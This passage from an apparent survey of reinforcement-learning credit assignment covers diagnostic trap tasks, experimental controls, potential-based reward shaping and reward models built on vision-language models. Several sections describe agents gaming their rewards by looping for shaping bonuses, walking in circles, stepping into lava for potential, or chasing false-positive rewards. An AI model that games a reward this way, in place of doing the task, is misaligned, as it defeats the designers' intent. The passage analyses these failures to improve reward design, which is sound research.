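The extra computation was easier to justify on a second task, *Skill vs. Luck*, where one simulation per episode was enough. The first of 100 actions selects a branch. On the luck branch, the agent has an even chance of an early reward whatever it does. On the skill branch, it gets a reward at the end only if its last action is right. An agent that still chooses its last action at random gets the same expected return from both branches, so it has no reason to prefer skill until it learns to choose that action correctly. Without added noise, several existing methods matched or beat φ-PPO. When Li and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, φ-PPO had the highest success rate, while PPO and REINFORCE failed. φ-PPO took twice as much computation to simulate each episode but needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

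## Building a grid-world trap and ruling out other explanations

Success rates on the Combinatorial Lock showed which methods failed but not why. Every trap test has the same problem. A trap test is a small environment built so that a learner that assigns credit wrongly takes a recognisably worse route. A learner can also take that route for other reasons, so a useful test needs controls that rule them out.

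Trap tests have no standard design or name. Researchers write about diagnostic tasks, distractions and deceptive rewards. The tests differ mainly in what makes it hard for the agent to assign credit to the right choice.

| What makes it hard | Examples |
|---|---|
| A smaller reward lies closer than the goal | The fork, AppleDistractions, mazes with rewards of 0.8 and 1.0 |
| All rewards arrive together at the end | Diamond-and-fire grids |
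| An early action changes the sign of later rewards | Triggers |
| Unrelated rewards arrive in between | Key-to-Door |
| Every step offers a way out | Combinatorial Lock |
| The agent has to remember something it saw | T-Mazes |

### A bait beside a distant goal

In *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive*, Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues (2019) built AppleDistractions, a much larger environment that resembles the fork. It is a level in DeepMind Lab, a 3D simulator, rather than a grid, and the agent sees only a first-person view. The agent starts between two corridors, each with several sections, and each section has two dead ends and one way through. One corridor contains apples worth 0.05 each, and the other has a single reward of 1 at the end of its last section. An episode lasts at most 1,350 steps, and the best policy is to go for the large reward.

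The researchers compared four agents, all using a form of Q-learning with a deep network. One learned from the task's rewards alone. Two learned from the task's rewards plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The fourth learned separate policies for the task and for exploring, and picked one at random for each of up to eight stretches of an episode. Only this agent learned to reach the large reward in all three runs. The others were easily distracted by the apples.

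The two policies shared one store of experience, so the task policy could learn from trips that the exploring policy had made. This is close to a control in which the experimenter supplies successful episodes. The task policy learned from those trips with an ordinary update rule, which suggests that the other agents mainly had trouble reaching the large reward often enough, and less trouble crediting the right actions for it. Zhang and colleagues also present the level as a test of exploration. Three runs are also very few, since an agent that fails half the time would still succeed in all three one time in eight.

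Jarboui and Akakzia (2022), in *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, used two mazes in which a ball rolls freely towards a reward of 0.8 or 1.0. They started the ball in every part of each maze and compared soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, with their own method. Soft actor-critic went for the smaller reward from more of the starting points than their method did. The smaller reward, which Jarboui and Akakzia call deceptive, may have been the right choice for an agent that discounts later rewards.

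### When the bait is the right answer

At γ = 0.9, going left on the fork is optimal, so better credit assignment would only make an agent more certain to go left. For a bait of size b on move m and a goal of size g on a later move n, the goal is worth more only if:

γ > (b/g)^(1/(n − m))

This is the general form of the fork's break-even point, 0.917. The threshold rises quickly as the bait grows or the goal moves away.

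| Bait on move 2 | Move on which the goal pays 1 | Right is best if γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.917 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.972 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.962 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.986 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.993 |

Suppose an experimenter studies delay by lengthening the right-hand corridor while keeping γ at 0.99. Once the goal takes 71 moves to reach, going left is the best policy. Agents that assign credit perfectly would then go left, and a graph of the results would show them failing at long delays.

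The same arithmetic applies to the mazes with rewards of 0.8 and 1.0. At γ = 0.99, the smaller reward is the better choice whenever the larger one takes at least 23 more steps to reach. Jarboui and Akakzia acknowledge that in a similar U-shaped maze with rewards of 0.9 and 1, the best discounted policy is likely to lead to the smaller reward from some starting points.

Their method changes the objective so that the weight on a reward first rises with delay and then falls, instead of shrinking from the first step. In one simple version, a reward on the k-th move has a weight of kγ^(k−1). At γ = 0.9, the bait on the fork is worth 0.90 and the goal is worth 3.87, so right becomes the best choice. An agent trained this way goes right because it has a different task, so its success isn't evidence of better credit assignment.

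Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that any problem with finitely many states and actions has a critical discount factor, above which a single policy remains optimal up to 1. This is the break-even point on the fork. In experiments on a small navigation grid, they found that the critical discount factor was about 0.83. Q-learning settled on worse policies with lower discount factors and learned more slowly with higher ones.

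The critical value is hard to calculate even when the rewards and transitions are known, and it differs between versions of the same environment. The best policy can also change and then change back as γ rises, so checking two values of γ doesn't show which policy is best between them. An experimenter therefore has to repeat the check for every maze and every discount factor in the study.

Researchers can easily miss this problem because they usually plot total reward without discounting. On such a plot, an agent trained on the fork at γ = 0.9 scores 0.5 for going left, whereas going right would score 1, even though its training objective favours left. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the general mismatch between what agents maximise and what researchers measure.

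AppleDistractions needs the same check. The agent chooses an action every four steps, so it makes at most about 337 choices per episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 per choice, a reward of 1 received after 300 choices would be worth about 0.05, the same as a single apple at the start.

### Rewards pooled at the end of the episode

The two grids in *Hindsight-DICE* make credit assignment difficult by withholding every reward until the episode ends, when the agent receives the total. A diamond adds 20 to the total, a fire subtracts 100 and each step subtracts 1. The episode ends when the agent reaches a goal square or hits the step limit, which is 50 on the smaller grid and 100 on the larger one.

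In one example, the agent walks through three fires, picks up a diamond and reaches the goal. Its total reward is −280, minus 1 for each step. An ordinary policy gradient makes every action in the episode less likely, including the one that collected the diamond. If γ is below 1, the policy gradient penalises that action more than the moves into the fires, because the diamond came later.

On the smaller grid, PPO settled on a worse policy, while the new method, H-DICE, quickly reached the maximum reward. These results are averages over three seeds (runs that differ only in their random numbers). H-DICE multiplies the episode's return by one minus the ratio of the policy's probability of the action to the hindsight probability, which takes the return into account. Dividing one estimate by the other gives unstable results, so H-DICE trains extra networks to estimate the ratio directly and keeps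 it between 0 and 1.

The grid is simple enough to check whether these weights assign credit correctly. At one square, moving left leads into a fire and moving right leads to a diamond. The table shows the weights calculated from the ratios reported at the end of training.

| Action and final return | Weight from direct division | Weight from H-DICE |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the fire, −100 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
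| Left to the fire, 69 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Right to the diamond, −100 | −3.02 | 0.86 |
| Right to the diamond, 69 | −0.95 | 0.99 |

Direct division wrongly gives a negative weight to the last case, collecting the diamond in a good episode, which makes the agent less likely to collect it. H-DICE avoids this mistake, but its weights for the two actions are nearly identical, so it hardly distinguishes the diamond from the fire at this square.

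H-DICE is also limited because its ratio never exceeds 1, so a negative return always makes an action less likely. In the episode with three fires, it would therefore still discourage the agent from collecting the diamond. *Hindsight-DICE* notes this restriction and reports that allowing larger ratios made little difference to performance.

H-DICE may therefore have succeeded for a reason other than identifying the responsible actions. It may have had an advantage over PPO because it learns directly from full returns, whereas PPO relies on a critic. A critic whose only input is the agent's square can't predict the final total accurately, for the same reason that Q-learning failed on the InferNet grid. Running REINFORCE on the same grid would test this explanation, because REINFORCE also learns from full returns but has no mechanism for identifying the responsible actions.

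The other missing control is a version of the grid that gives each reward immediately. The experimenters ran such a control only on two larger tasks, where H-DICE did slightly better than PPO on *LunarLander* but learned much more slowly on *HalfCheetah*, a simulated running robot. If PPO solved the diamond grid with immediate rewards, the delay would be the likely cause of its failure with delayed rewards. If it still failed, the cause would be the layout or PPO's settings.

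That comparison requires γ = 1, because pooling rewards can change the best route when γ is lower. Suppose an agent next to the goal has a total of 60 and could raise it to 65 by spending 15 more steps to fetch another diamond. With immediate rewards and γ = 0.99, the detour is worthwhile, because the agent has already received its earlier rewards. With pooled rewards, the detour delays the whole total, so it is worth only 0.99¹⁵ × 65, or about 56, compared with 60 for finishing now. If the pooled total is −150, the agent does better to wander until time runs out, because each step lowers the total by 1 but discounting shrinks the loss by 1%, or about 1.5.

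### Early actions that change the sign of later rewards

In the Triggers task, an early action changes what later actions are worth. Some rewards are negative until the agent has activated every trigger, and positive afterwards. The task comes from *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, by Ferret, Marinier and colleagues, and Pignatelli and colleagues include it among their diagnostic tasks.

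This can trap an agent. Suppose there are three triggers, and each prize on the grid is worth −1 until the agent has activated them all and +1 afterwards. An untrained agent happens to activate each trigger half the time before it reaches the prizes. All three are active in one episode out of eight, so the average prize is worth −0.75. The agent learns to avoid prizes, which is sensible given how it currently behaves. But once it avoids prizes, it gains nothing by activating the triggers, so it has no reason to learn to activate them.

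On the fork, turning right has the same value whatever the agent does later, but in this example, activating the last trigger is worth 2 for every prize the agent goes on to collect. An experimenter who measures how much credit the trigger receives therefore also has to measure how often the agent collects prizes. Otherwise, if the agent collects none, a correct estimate of zero could look like a failure of credit assignment.

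Adding triggers makes success both rarer and harder to credit. With ten triggers, the same untrained agent would activate them all once in 1,024 episodes. A test of credit assignment should therefore use one trigger and increase its distance from the prizes, or supply episodes in which all the triggers are active.

Ferret and colleagues were interested in transfer, which means using what an agent learned in one environment to speed up learning in another. They suggest that credit assignment can reveal structure the two environments share. Triggers fits this idea because an experimenter can rearrange the map without changing the rule that the triggers come first. The experimenter can also check a trained credit model by moving a trigger and seeing whether the model credits the trigger in its new position or the old square.

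### Separating memory from credit assignment

An agent that can't see which triggers are active has to remember them, and it may fail because of poor memory alone. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines memory and credit assignment separately. The memory length of a policy is the number of recent observations that its choice of action depends on. The credit assignment length of a choice is the smallest number of steps after which the best action has earned strictly more than any worse one. The credit assignment length of a whole task is the longest one that the best policy encounters.

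On the fork, the memory length is 1, because the current cell is all the agent needs to know. The credit assignment length is 10, because turning right doesn't pull ahead until the tenth move. Ni and colleagues estimated both lengths by hand for many existing tasks, including these:

| Task | Memory needed to act well | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | Whole episode | 1 |
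| Active T-Maze | Whole episode | Whole episode |
| Umbrella problem | Current observation | Whole episode |
| Key-to-Door | Short | Whole episode |
| Robot control with pooled rewards | Current observation | Whole episode |

When rewards are pooled into one final reward, the agent can act well without any memory, but predicting that reward requires a memory of the whole episode. A critic can therefore fail on the diamond-and-fire grid even though the best policy there depends only on what the agent currently sees.

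The two T-Mazes are meant to separate memory from credit assignment. A long corridor leads to a junction with a possible goal on each side, and a sign shows which one gives a reward of 1. In the passive version, the agent starts at the sign and has to remember it until the junction. The agent receives a small penalty for each step on which it falls behind, so it gets immediate feedback on its moves along the corridor and needs little exploration.

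In the active version, the sign is one cell to the left of the start. The agent has to step away from the junction to read the sign, then turn round and walk the length of the corridor. Reading the sign affects the agent's rewards only on the last move, when it raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

Ni and colleagues trained some agents with an LSTM for memory and others with a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. In the passive maze, the transformer agents succeeded at every length up to 1,500 steps, while the LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. Because the transformer agents could remember for much longer than 250 steps and had reached the junction, the researchers concluded that credit assignment was the bottleneck.

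This is strong evidence that memory wasn't the problem, but it doesn't fully rule out too little exploration. An agent learns the value of the sign only from episodes in which it reads the sign and then reaches the junction. If it usually goes right and picks one of the four directions at random 10% of the time, it visits the sign first in only 2.5% of episodes. Training the agent on added episodes that include the sign would test this. Another control would keep the sign's message on display once the agent has read it. The agent would still have to credit its first step but would no longer have to remember the message.

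Credit assignment length is a good measure of delay, but it doesn't reliably show how strong a trap is. The fork has a length of 10 whether the bait is worth 0.5 or nothing. If the first move to the right also gave a reward of 0.01, the length would fall to 1, because right would be ahead after one move. Left would still be ahead from the second move to the ninth, so the bait would be almost as tempting as before. The definition also ignores random rewards, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge.

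### Calculating the best route

A full test starts by calculating the best route exactly, which value iteration can do on a small grid. It sets every cell's value to zero, then repeatedly updates each cell using the move that gives the highest total of immediate reward plus γ times the next cell's value. In a deterministic maze where every route ends, the number of rounds needed for the values to stop changing equals the number of moves in the longest route, which is ten on the fork.

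The experimenter should also calculate the best route for an agent that keeps exploring. Exploration doesn't change the best route on the ordinary fork, because nothing can go wrong in the corridors. In the version with nine chances to fail, an agent that picks a move at random 10% of the time takes the wrong option on 5% of its moves and survives all nine choices with probability 0.63. At γ = 0.99, turning right is then worth 0.58, still more than the bait's 0.495. If the agent picks at random 20% of the time, turning right is worth only 0.35, so turning left is correct for a learner that estimates the value of its actual behaviour, including its random moves.

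### Three controls

The next step is to remove the delay, the exploration problem and the memory problem, one at a time.

| Control | How to do it on the fork |
|---|---|
| Immediate rewards | Pay 0.914 for turning right or 0.495 for turning left, with nothing later |
| Supplied successes | Choose the direction for the agent in some episodes |
| Full visibility | Show the agent its cell, which is all it needs |

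The immediate rewards in the table keep both action values exactly as they were at γ = 0.99. If the agent still goes left, the delay can't be the reason. A policy gradient with a low baseline can fail this control, as it did on the two-armed bandit.

Supplied successes are harder to use with a policy gradient than with Q-learning, which can learn from any trip, whoever chose the direction. A policy gradient has to correct for the experimenter's choice, usually by multiplying the update by the policy's probability of making that choice and dividing by the experimenter's. Suppose the experimenter sends the agent right half the time, but the policy would go right only 1% of the time. The correction then shrinks the update for going right to a fiftieth of its size, so the successes barely affect a policy that already rarely goes right. The experimenter should therefore supply them from the start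 of training.

Pignatelli and colleagues leave open how many successes a method needs before its failure counts as bad credit assignment. In a maze this small, simple learners can serve as a reference. With a learning rate of 0.1, Monte Carlo learning needs 8 trips to the goal and the one-step rule needs 100. An experimenter can supply 10, 100 and then 1,000 trips down each corridor. If 10 are enough, the agent originally failed because it reached the goal too rarely. If even 1,000 aren't enough, the method assigns credit worse than the one-step rule.

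To make the environment fully visible, the observation should include everything that affects later rewards, such as which triggers are active in Triggers or the total so far on the diamond-and-fire grid. But this can disadvantage some methods. Synthetic returns, for example, stop crediting the key if the agent can see at the door that it has one. A fair comparison therefore needs results with the information visible and with it hidden.

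### Changing one thing at a time

An experimenter can then vary the delay, the size of the bait and the noise separately. If γ = 1, going right remains the best choice throughout, as long as the bait is worth less than the goal. Setting γ = 1 also widens the gap between the two routes from 0.419 to 0.5.

The experimenter can vary the delay by lengthening the one-way corridor, which adds waiting time but no decisions. Enlarging an open grid also lengthens the delay, but it gives the agent more places to get lost, which affected the *Trace-Back* results.

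The effects of noise and bait size are harder to separate. Suppose the experimenter adds random rewards that average zero and give each return a standard deviation of s. By the earlier formula, a learner that compares average returns needs 8s²/d² trips down each corridor, where d is the gap between the routes' average returns. With s = 1, this is 32 trips for a bait of 0.5 but 800 for a bait of 0.9. An agent that fails only with the larger bait may therefore have too little data. The experimenter can check this by repeating the test without noise or by increasing the training time in line with the formula.

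### What to record

Average return doesn't show how agents differ from one another. On the fork without discounting, an average of 0.75 could mean that every agent goes right half the time, or that half the agents always go right and the other half always go left. Agents in the first group may still improve with training, but half of the second group may be permanently stuck.

The experimenter should therefore record, throughout training, how likely each agent is to turn right, how often it reaches the goal, and its estimated value for each turn if it has one. These estimates can be compared with the exact values. For the one-step rule, the formula derived earlier gives the expected estimate after any number of trips to the goal. If the estimate follows that formula, the agent is learning properly, only slowly, and more trips will correct the estimate.

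The share of seeds that fail matters as much as the average. If 30% of runs fail, three seeds will show no failures about a third of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Twenty out of twenty lower that limit to 14%, and a hundred out of a hundred lower it to 3%. Small grids need so little compute that they can be run hundreds of times.

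### Reading the results

Together, the controls and records point to different causes.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The exact calculation favours left | The agent has learned its task correctly |
| The agent goes left even with immediate rewards | Early commitment, poor settings or a bug |
| A few supplied trips are enough to make it go right | Too little exploration |
| Hundreds of supplied trips leave the estimate for right too low | Slow or wrong credit assignment |
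| Revealing hidden information makes it go right | A memory problem |
| Its estimate for right is higher, but its policy almost never goes right | Lock-in |
| It goes left only when rewards are noisy | Too little data, or a method that doesn't filter out unrelated rewards |

Several causes can also act together. If bad credit assignment in the first few episodes stopped the agent from going right, supplying successful episodes could fix its behaviour and make exploration look like the only problem. The record of those early episodes would show that credit assignment had failed first.

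The controls can also support different explanations. If immediate rewards correct the learner's choice, and so do a hundred supplied trips, then the delay clearly matters, but the learner can cope with it if it gets enough successes. The remedy could then be either a faster credit assignment rule or more exploration, and comparing the number of trips each one saves would show which is more efficient.

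### From a small grid to a larger system

These checks rely on knowing the best route, which is rarely possible in larger systems. Ni and colleagues estimate that the worst-case time to calculate a task's credit assignment length is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the square of the episode length. For a grid with 100 cells, four actions and 100 steps, that is about four million operations, which is trivial for a computer. The time to calculate memory length can grow exponentially with episode length. When an agent learns from camera images, as in AppleDistractions, neither calculation is realistic.

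A small grid also lets the learner store a separate value for every cell, but a table like this can't reveal the effects of sharing parameters. A neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so an update after one step changes its estimates for others. This can help if credit spreads to similar choices, or do harm if it spreads to choices that only look similar.

Results from small networks also may not hold for large ones. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, adding layers to the transformer helped considerably at credit assignment lengths of up to about 100 steps, but not at longer ones, and four layers did no better than two. These networks were small and learned each task from scratch, so we can't tell from these results how a much larger network would do, especially one that had already learned from other data that keys open doors.

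An update rule does the same arithmetic in a large environment as on a grid. A one-step rule still has to pass a reward back through every intermediate estimate, unless something else in the system provides a shortcut. So a failure on a grid is a specific reason to look for the same problem elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence, because each grid tests only the difficulties its designer included. COCOA, for example, succeeded on Key-to-Door but then had trouble with the umbrella problem.

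## What the failure implies for reward design

A designer can often shorten the delay by rewarding progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping. An early choice then gets feedback within a few steps. But the agent may learn to collect the extra rewards instead of finishing the task.

Suppose the goal on the fork lies just behind the end wall of the left-hand corridor, and the right-hand corridor loops around to it. A designer who overlooks the wall adds a bonus of 0.25 for each move along the left-hand corridor, because each one brings the agent closer to the goal. Going left is now worth 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.993, while going right is still worth 0.914, so even a learner that assigns credit perfectly will go left.

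In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write extra rewards for DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model made a similar mistake in one version, which gave 0.02 for every forward move. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in only about 5% of episodes. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, receiving 0.02 at every step forever is worth 2, while reaching the goal earns at most 1.

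### Rewarding changes in potential

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of extra reward never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state a potential Φ, a number that rates how promising the state looks. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by entering a promising state and loses by leaving it. Over an episode of T moves, from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to:

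[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. The sum therefore telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This is the same for every route from s₀, so adding it doesn't change how the routes rank by return.

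This holds at the fork even with a badly chosen potential. Suppose the designer who overlooked the wall sets Φ to 0.2 at the fork, 0.7 in the left-hand corridor, and 0 everywhere else.

| | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward on the first move | 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.493 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Total reward on the last move | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 | 1 |
| Value from the fork | 0.295 | 0.714 |

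Both values are 0.2 lower than before, and the gap between them is still 0.419. The zero potential at the end matters because if the bait cell kept a potential of 0.7, going left would be worth 0.981 and become the best route.

The theorem also has a converse, restated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Apart from rescaling the rewards, no other extra reward for moves between states is sure to preserve the best policies if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works. The paper also points out that single steps in a loop can earn a positive extra reward under this scheme, contrary to the common claim that an agent earns nothing for going round in a loop. The discounted total of the extra reward is the same for every policy, so collecting it in a loop can't raise the return.

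### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how soon a learner finds it. With the bad potential above and a learning rate of 0.1, the one-step rule still needs 100 trips to the goal, the same as without shaping. In the meantime, shaping makes the bait look better. After 20 trips each way, the estimate for left is ahead by 0.49 instead of 0.30, so a policy based on these estimates would commit to left sooner.

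A good potential can remove the delay. If Φ is each state's value under the best policy, then Φ is 0.914 at the fork and 0.5 in the left-hand corridor. The total reward is zero for every move along the right-hand route and 0.495 − 0.914 = −0.419 for the first move to the left, so the learner prefers right after a single trip left. But calculating this potential requires solving the maze first. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping by potential is equivalent to starting the learner's value estimates at Φ, so it gives the agent a first guess, as Sutton and Barto recommend.

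Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their agents used PPO and saw only a small area around themselves. In one task, LavaCrossing, a line of lava with a single gap divides a 9-by-9 grid, and the goal is on the far side. One group's potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another's used the length of the shortest open path. A third group got a bonus for moving closer in a straight line but lost nothing for moving away. The table shows averages over ten runs of each kind with a 7-by-7 view.

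| Extra reward | Final success rate | Early training episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 28.9% |
| Bonus for progress only | 0% | 7.7% |

The progress bonus failed in all 20 runs across this task and a version with a wall instead of lava. An agent can step back and forth between two cells and collect the bonus each time. Repeating this forever is worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. The straight-line potential used the same distances, but the agent gained nothing lasting from stepping back and forth.

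The shortest-path potential helped because the agents' main difficulty was finding the gap. Without shaping, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended on the near side of the lava. The potential's advantage over no shaping was borderline with the wider view (p = 0.0499), but clearer in a repeat test with a 5-by-5 view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential, which ignores the lava, made no clear difference to learning speed.

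Shaping did make more agents die early on, because the guarantee requires the potential to be 0 at the end of the episode. Both potentials started at −1 and rose to 0 at the goal. Lava also ends the episode, so its potential has to be 0 too, and an agent that steps into it gains all the remaining potential at once. Halfway to the goal, that is about 0.5, while the best safe step earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted shaping reward, so dying is never the best policy. But an untrained agent first learns from the immediate reward, and here the shaping rewarded it for stepping into lava.

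Khabibullaev and Dandekar also found a failure that they couldn't explain. In the version with a wall and a 5-by-5 view, all ten agents without shaping learned, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did and went round in loops. A negative potential gives a small positive reward, (γ − 1)Φ, for standing still. This seemed a likely cause, but two of ten runs still failed when Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential to make that reward negative.

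### A distractor worth a hundredth of the goal

Other methods let the agent learn its own intermediate rewards. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) tested several of them in CHAIN and ROOM, two small environments with a distractor.

In CHAIN, the agent starts in the middle of a line of cells. The goal is 20 cells to the right, and once there, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps pushing right. A distractor 15 cells to the left gives 0.01. An episode lasts at most 40 steps, γ is 0.99, and 5% of moves go the wrong way. From the start, even a single reward at the goal is worth about 0.82, compared with 0.009 for one at the distractor, so going left is worse even after discounting.

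An agent that moves at random collects the distractor's reward in about one episode in 87 and the goal's reward in about one in 1,470. It therefore has about 17 chances to learn from the distractor for each chance to learn from the goal.

Devidze compared six kinds of reward:

- the original reward alone
- the original reward plus a bonus for visiting rarely seen states
- the original reward plus one of three kinds of learned reward
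- EXPLORS, Devidze's method, which adds both a learned reward and the bonus

SORS trains a reward function to rank episodes in the same order as the original reward. The other two methods that learn a reward, an adapted form of LIRPG and the learned part of EXPLORS, adjust the rewards in the direction that should improve the agent's return under the original reward.

EXPLORS did best with both REINFORCE and Q-learning, with or without the distractor. With the distractor, all three kinds of learned reward could fail or lead to a worse policy when used without the bonus. SORS is weak here because its ranking records that an episode with a reward of 0.01 beats one with no reward, but not that the goal is worth a hundred times more. Until the agent finds the goal, episodes that reach the distractor rank highest.

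In the ROOM experiment, Devidze repeated the comparison on a grid of four rooms, with the goal in the top right corner and a distractor worth 0.01 in the bottom left room. Devidze kept the same settings, used only REINFORCE, and again found EXPLORS the most effective.

These experiments don't separate better credit assignment from better exploration, since the bonus also leads the agent to the goal more often. A theorem in the thesis does separate them, for a simplified learner on a chain where moves never go wrong and there is no distractor. With 20 cells to the right of the start and 40 to the left, it gives these learning times:

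| Extra reward | Steps needed to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| None | At least 524,288 on average |
| Learned reward only | At least 524,288 on average |
| Exploration bonus only | 1,240 |
| Both | At most 62 |

The learned reward can't help before the first success, because there is nothing to learn it from. After that, it carries credit back to the start immediately, whereas the bonus alone needs a separate success for each cell. In the proof, the learned reward is a difference in potential, calculated from the first successful episode. On this chain, exploration accounts for a speed-up by a factor of more than 400, and credit assignment for a further factor of 20.

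Devidze tested hand-designed rewards in an earlier version of ROOM that had no distractor. The goal was worth 10 and γ was 0.95. Devidze picked five important cells, such as the entrances to rooms, and gave +1 for the best action in each and −1 for any other. Q-learning then settled on a worse policy. An agent can exploit such a bonus by walking through a doorway, stepping back and walking through again. If nothing interrupts the agent, a reward of 1 on every second step is worth about 10.3, slightly more than reaching the goal immediately.

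A method called EXPRD fixed the problem using the same five cells. It optimises the size of each reward under the constraint that the best policies stay the best. It did about as well with three cells it selected itself. But EXPRD needs an expert who already knows the best policy, so it is better suited to teaching an agent a known solution than to finding a new one.

### False rewards from learned models

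Designers increasingly use vision-language models, which relate images to text, to reward an agent for following written instructions. The model rewards the agent according to how closely its latest behavior seems to match the current instruction. In a false negative, the model withholds a reward the agent has earned, so the original delay remains. In a false positive, the model rewards the agent for something it hasn't done, which creates a bait.

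Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives were common and more harmful than false negatives. Their reward models gave high scores to reversed actions, half-finished tasks, and behaviour paired with an instruction not to do it. On a MiniGrid task that involves visiting objects in the right order, agents trained with these rewards scored 12.4 or 19.4, depending on the reward model. Plain PPO scored 24.9, and PPO with a novelty bonus scored 55.5.

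To isolate the effect of the errors, they replaced the models with simulated ones in the opening rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the agent must fetch a key before it can leave through a door. All the agents also had a novelty bonus.

| Simulated reward for following instructions | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Correct | 100% |
| Small rewards for merely coming near each target | 73.3% |
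| Rewards for completing instructions in any order | 16.7% |

In the last case, the agents kept trying to carry out the final instruction, to walk left to the door, without having fetched the key. They stayed near the start despite the novelty bonus. The optimal behaviour was still to complete every instruction, which would have earned the highest total reward. But the false rewards for the wrong behaviour came sooner, as the bait on the fork does.

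A reward model's accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to this risk. In *Crafter*, a two-dimensional survival game, at least 97% of the rewards that each model gave on the test data were correct, but agents trained with them still did worse than plain PPO. An agent learns to go wherever the model gives reward, including situations that the test data didn't cover and the model gets wrong. However, the poor results in *Crafter* can't be blamed on the reward models alone, because the fixed list of instructions also hindered the agents, for instance by not accounting for zombie attacks.

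Huang and colleagues proposed a more cautious reward called BiMI. It gives a reward at most once per instruction, only when the model's confidence is very high, and gives less for instructions that the model marks as completed suspiciously often. On the MiniGrid task, this raised the two scores from 12.4 and 19.4 to 37.5 and 33.6, still well below the 55.5 for novelty alone. The full method lowered scores in *Crafter*, where an agent has to repeat actions such as drinking to survive. BiMI was most useful in *Montezuma's Revenge* when combined with a novelty bonus, scoring 0.267 and 0.279, compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone.

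A more recent approach uses the vision-language model to produce a potential instead of a reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the best policies then stay the same however wrong the model is, even if the potential changes during training, as long as the potential is zero at the end of an episode. The shaping therefore can't make the wrong behaviour optimal, but agents can still fail as they did in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the best policy was already the right one and most agents never reached it.

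### Choosing a reward

The simplest option is to reward only the outcome. This adds no new rewards that could mislead the agent, but whether it works depends on how often an untrained agent succeeds. Wang and colleagues compared it with adding extra rewards written by a person or by Claude Haiku 4.5. In the refined version, the model could revise its rewards up to three times after short training runs. The table shows average success rates over ten runs.

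| Task | Outcome only | Language model, one attempt | Language model, refined | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Extra rewards helped most where the agent rarely succeeded without them and where the task had clear stages, such as picking up a key. In LavaGap and FourRooms, none of the extra rewards did better than rewarding the outcome alone. A short run without extra rewards is therefore a useful first step, and it takes little compute.

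The reason refinement helped is less clear. During the short runs, the method flagged high total reward combined with low success, the pattern produced by the agent that walked in circles. But when Wang and colleagues removed these warnings and kept only a general list of common mistakes in the prompt, success was still 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor. When they gave the one-attempt version the same list and compared three language models, no benefit from refinement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

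Potential-based shaping is the safest way to add information the designer already has, as long as the potential accounts for walls and other obstacles. The evidence from LavaCrossing supports using it in this case. Its drawback, Devidze notes, is that it assigns a number to every state, so mistakes are harder for a person to spot than in a short list of subgoals. The idea is also used outside mazes. For example, *PGPO* (2026) applies it to credit assignment in language-model agents.

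Learned intermediate rewards depend less on the designer's knowledge and more on the agent's own experience. They work best once the agent has some successes to learn from, as the chain theorem shows, and RUDDER's redistributed rewards have the same requirement. A reward model trained on other data can provide rewards before the first success, but its false positives then become the main risk.

The designer can also keep the task's reward and change the learner. In the fork task, eligibility traces sped up learning without adding a reward that could draw the agent away from the goal. Traces help only an agent that reaches the goal, and a novelty bonus can help it get there. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, PPO always reached the exit with the bonus and never without it.

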